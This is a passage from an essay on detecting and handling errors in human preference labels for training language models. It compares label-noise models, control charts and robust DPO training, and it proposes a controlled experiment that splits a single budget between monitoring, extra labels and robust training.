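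Some faults are also too large or too systematic for an algorithm to handle. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. An inspector comparing even 20 random examples with the original ratings would probably have noticed it.

Factory checks also have limits. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the software showed them the response they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91 per cent of the time. Many then justified a choice they hadn't made, and these explanations were as long as the genuine ones and took as long to write. A written reason, which several annotation projects use as a check, is therefore weaker evidence of a considered choice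 than it appears, although the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

### Shared bias and contested values

Like control charts, the label-noise methods can't detect a mistake that all the annotators have shared from the start. If most but not all of them make the mistake, Dawid–Skene lowers the scores of those who avoid it.

The mathematics of the label-noise methods does not determine which side is right. In the model from Shejole and colleagues, reversing the sign of every reward and every annotator's competence leaves all the predictions unchanged, and the model that Luo and colleagues use has the same symmetry. The developer has to assume that most annotators are better than chance, which is false on pairs where a long, confident answer misleads nearly everyone.

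*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested this kind of error by reversing labels either at random or according to the length of the responses. These are the percentages of test pairs that the trained models ranked correctly, where Dr. DPO is a method designed to withstand noise:

| Share reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
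| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

For plain DPO, reversing 10 per cent of the labels by length did more harm than reversing 40 per cent at random. Dr. DPO did much better than plain DPO when 10 per cent were reversed by length, but worse when more were reversed, possibly because a method that gives less weight to labels it can't predict will start to give less weight to the correct ones once it has learned the bias. The figures for DPO don't fall steadily, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

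Contested questions cause a different failure. An observed split of 74 to 26 could mean that 90 per cent of people prefer one response and a fifth of the labels are wrong, or that every label is right and people really are divided 74 to 26. If the second is true and a developer corrects for label errors anyway, the model is trained to treat some real minority preferences as noise.

Dawid–Skene can give too little weight to annotators with minority tastes, even on factual questions. Suppose a quarter of the pairs depend on whether people like brief answers, and the rest depend on facts. Most annotators prefer brief answers, a minority prefers detail, and everyone is right about the facts 90 per cent of the time. If the method treats the majority's taste as correct, it estimates an error rate of 7.5 per cent for majority members and 32.5 per cent for minority members. A minority member's vote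 on a factual question then has less than a third of the weight of a majority member's, although both are equally accurate. Estimating reliability separately for facts and for taste would avoid this.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) preserves disagreement between annotators by training on soft labels. If 60 per cent of annotators choose a response, the model is trained on that share instead of treating the response as the outright winner. This keeps minority opinions but also careless clicks, so a developer still needs another way to tell them apart.

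### Using the approaches together

Dawid–Skene could make control charts practical for individual annotators. A gold-item chart takes about seven weeks to detect that one annotator's error rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. If colleagues judge the same pairs, Dawid–Skene can estimate the error rate from all of the annotator's labels. At 100 pairs a day, a weekly estimate would use 500 labels, and the upper control limit would be about 14 per cent. A doubled error rate would almost certainly exceed that limit in the first full week.

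The true limits would have to be somewhat wider, because the method also has to estimate the right answers. The developer should estimate each week separately, because refitting the model to the whole history every Friday would blend good and bad weeks and shift points already on the chart. Differences in preference would count as errors, but a chart used only to detect changes would still work if the mix of pairs stays the same. To catch a change that affects the whole team, the developer would need to include some pairs with settled answers, just as the GitHub study anchored its estimates on human labels.

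Repeated pairs can help set the flip rate for robust training. For example, the 68 per cent self-agreement in the three-day retest would suggest a flip rate of about 20 per cent. Measuring self-agreement every month would show when the assumed flip rate was out of date. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest multiplying each annotator's contribution to the training loss by a score for her consistency. Both ideas need care with close pairs, because even a careful annotator may change her mind about them.

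Error detectors are most useful in root-cause analysis. Sorting flagged labels by vendor, device and guideline version may reveal a cluster worth investigating. A random sample is then needed to test whether the suspected cause raises the error rate, because the detector may instead be worse at judging one vendor's prompts.

### An experiment with one budget

None of these studies divides a single budget between process monitoring, extra labels and robust training to see which produces the best model. Such an experiment could give each group of annotators the same amount of money, enough for 60,000 judgments, with managers' and investigators' time charged to the budget:

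| Group | How it spends the budget | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One label on each of 60,000 pairs | DPO |
| Monitoring | One label on each of 50,000 pairs, and the rest on gold items, repeats and investigations | DPO |
| Extra labels | Three labels on each of 20,000 pairs | Dawid–Skene, then DPO |
| Robust training | One label on each of 58,000 pairs, and 2,000 repeats to estimate the flip rate | Corrected loss |
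| Combined | The same as monitoring | Corrected loss |

The experimenters would assign whole teams to groups at random, because annotators who work together share instructions and habits. Partway through, they would introduce two faults on dates that the managers didn't know. A tighter time limit would cause scattered mistakes, and a display error that hides the end of long responses would bias everyone's judgments in the same direction. Managers in the monitoring and combined groups could correct whatever they found.

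To measure label quality, a fresh panel would judge a random sample of pairs, with at least 20 people per pair to show which pairs are close calls. Other people would compare the trained models' responses without knowing which group produced them. In the DPO results from Luo and colleagues, win rates at a 20 per cent flip rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With that much variation, detecting a three-point difference with 80 per cent power takes about six independent teams per group. Differences between teams would raise that number.

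Every group would then label a second batch with no money for new investigations. Extra labels and robust training might well do better on the first batch, since monitoring costs money before it finds anything. The second batch would show whether the causes removed through monitoring came back, and how many batches a project would need to recover the cost of the investigation.
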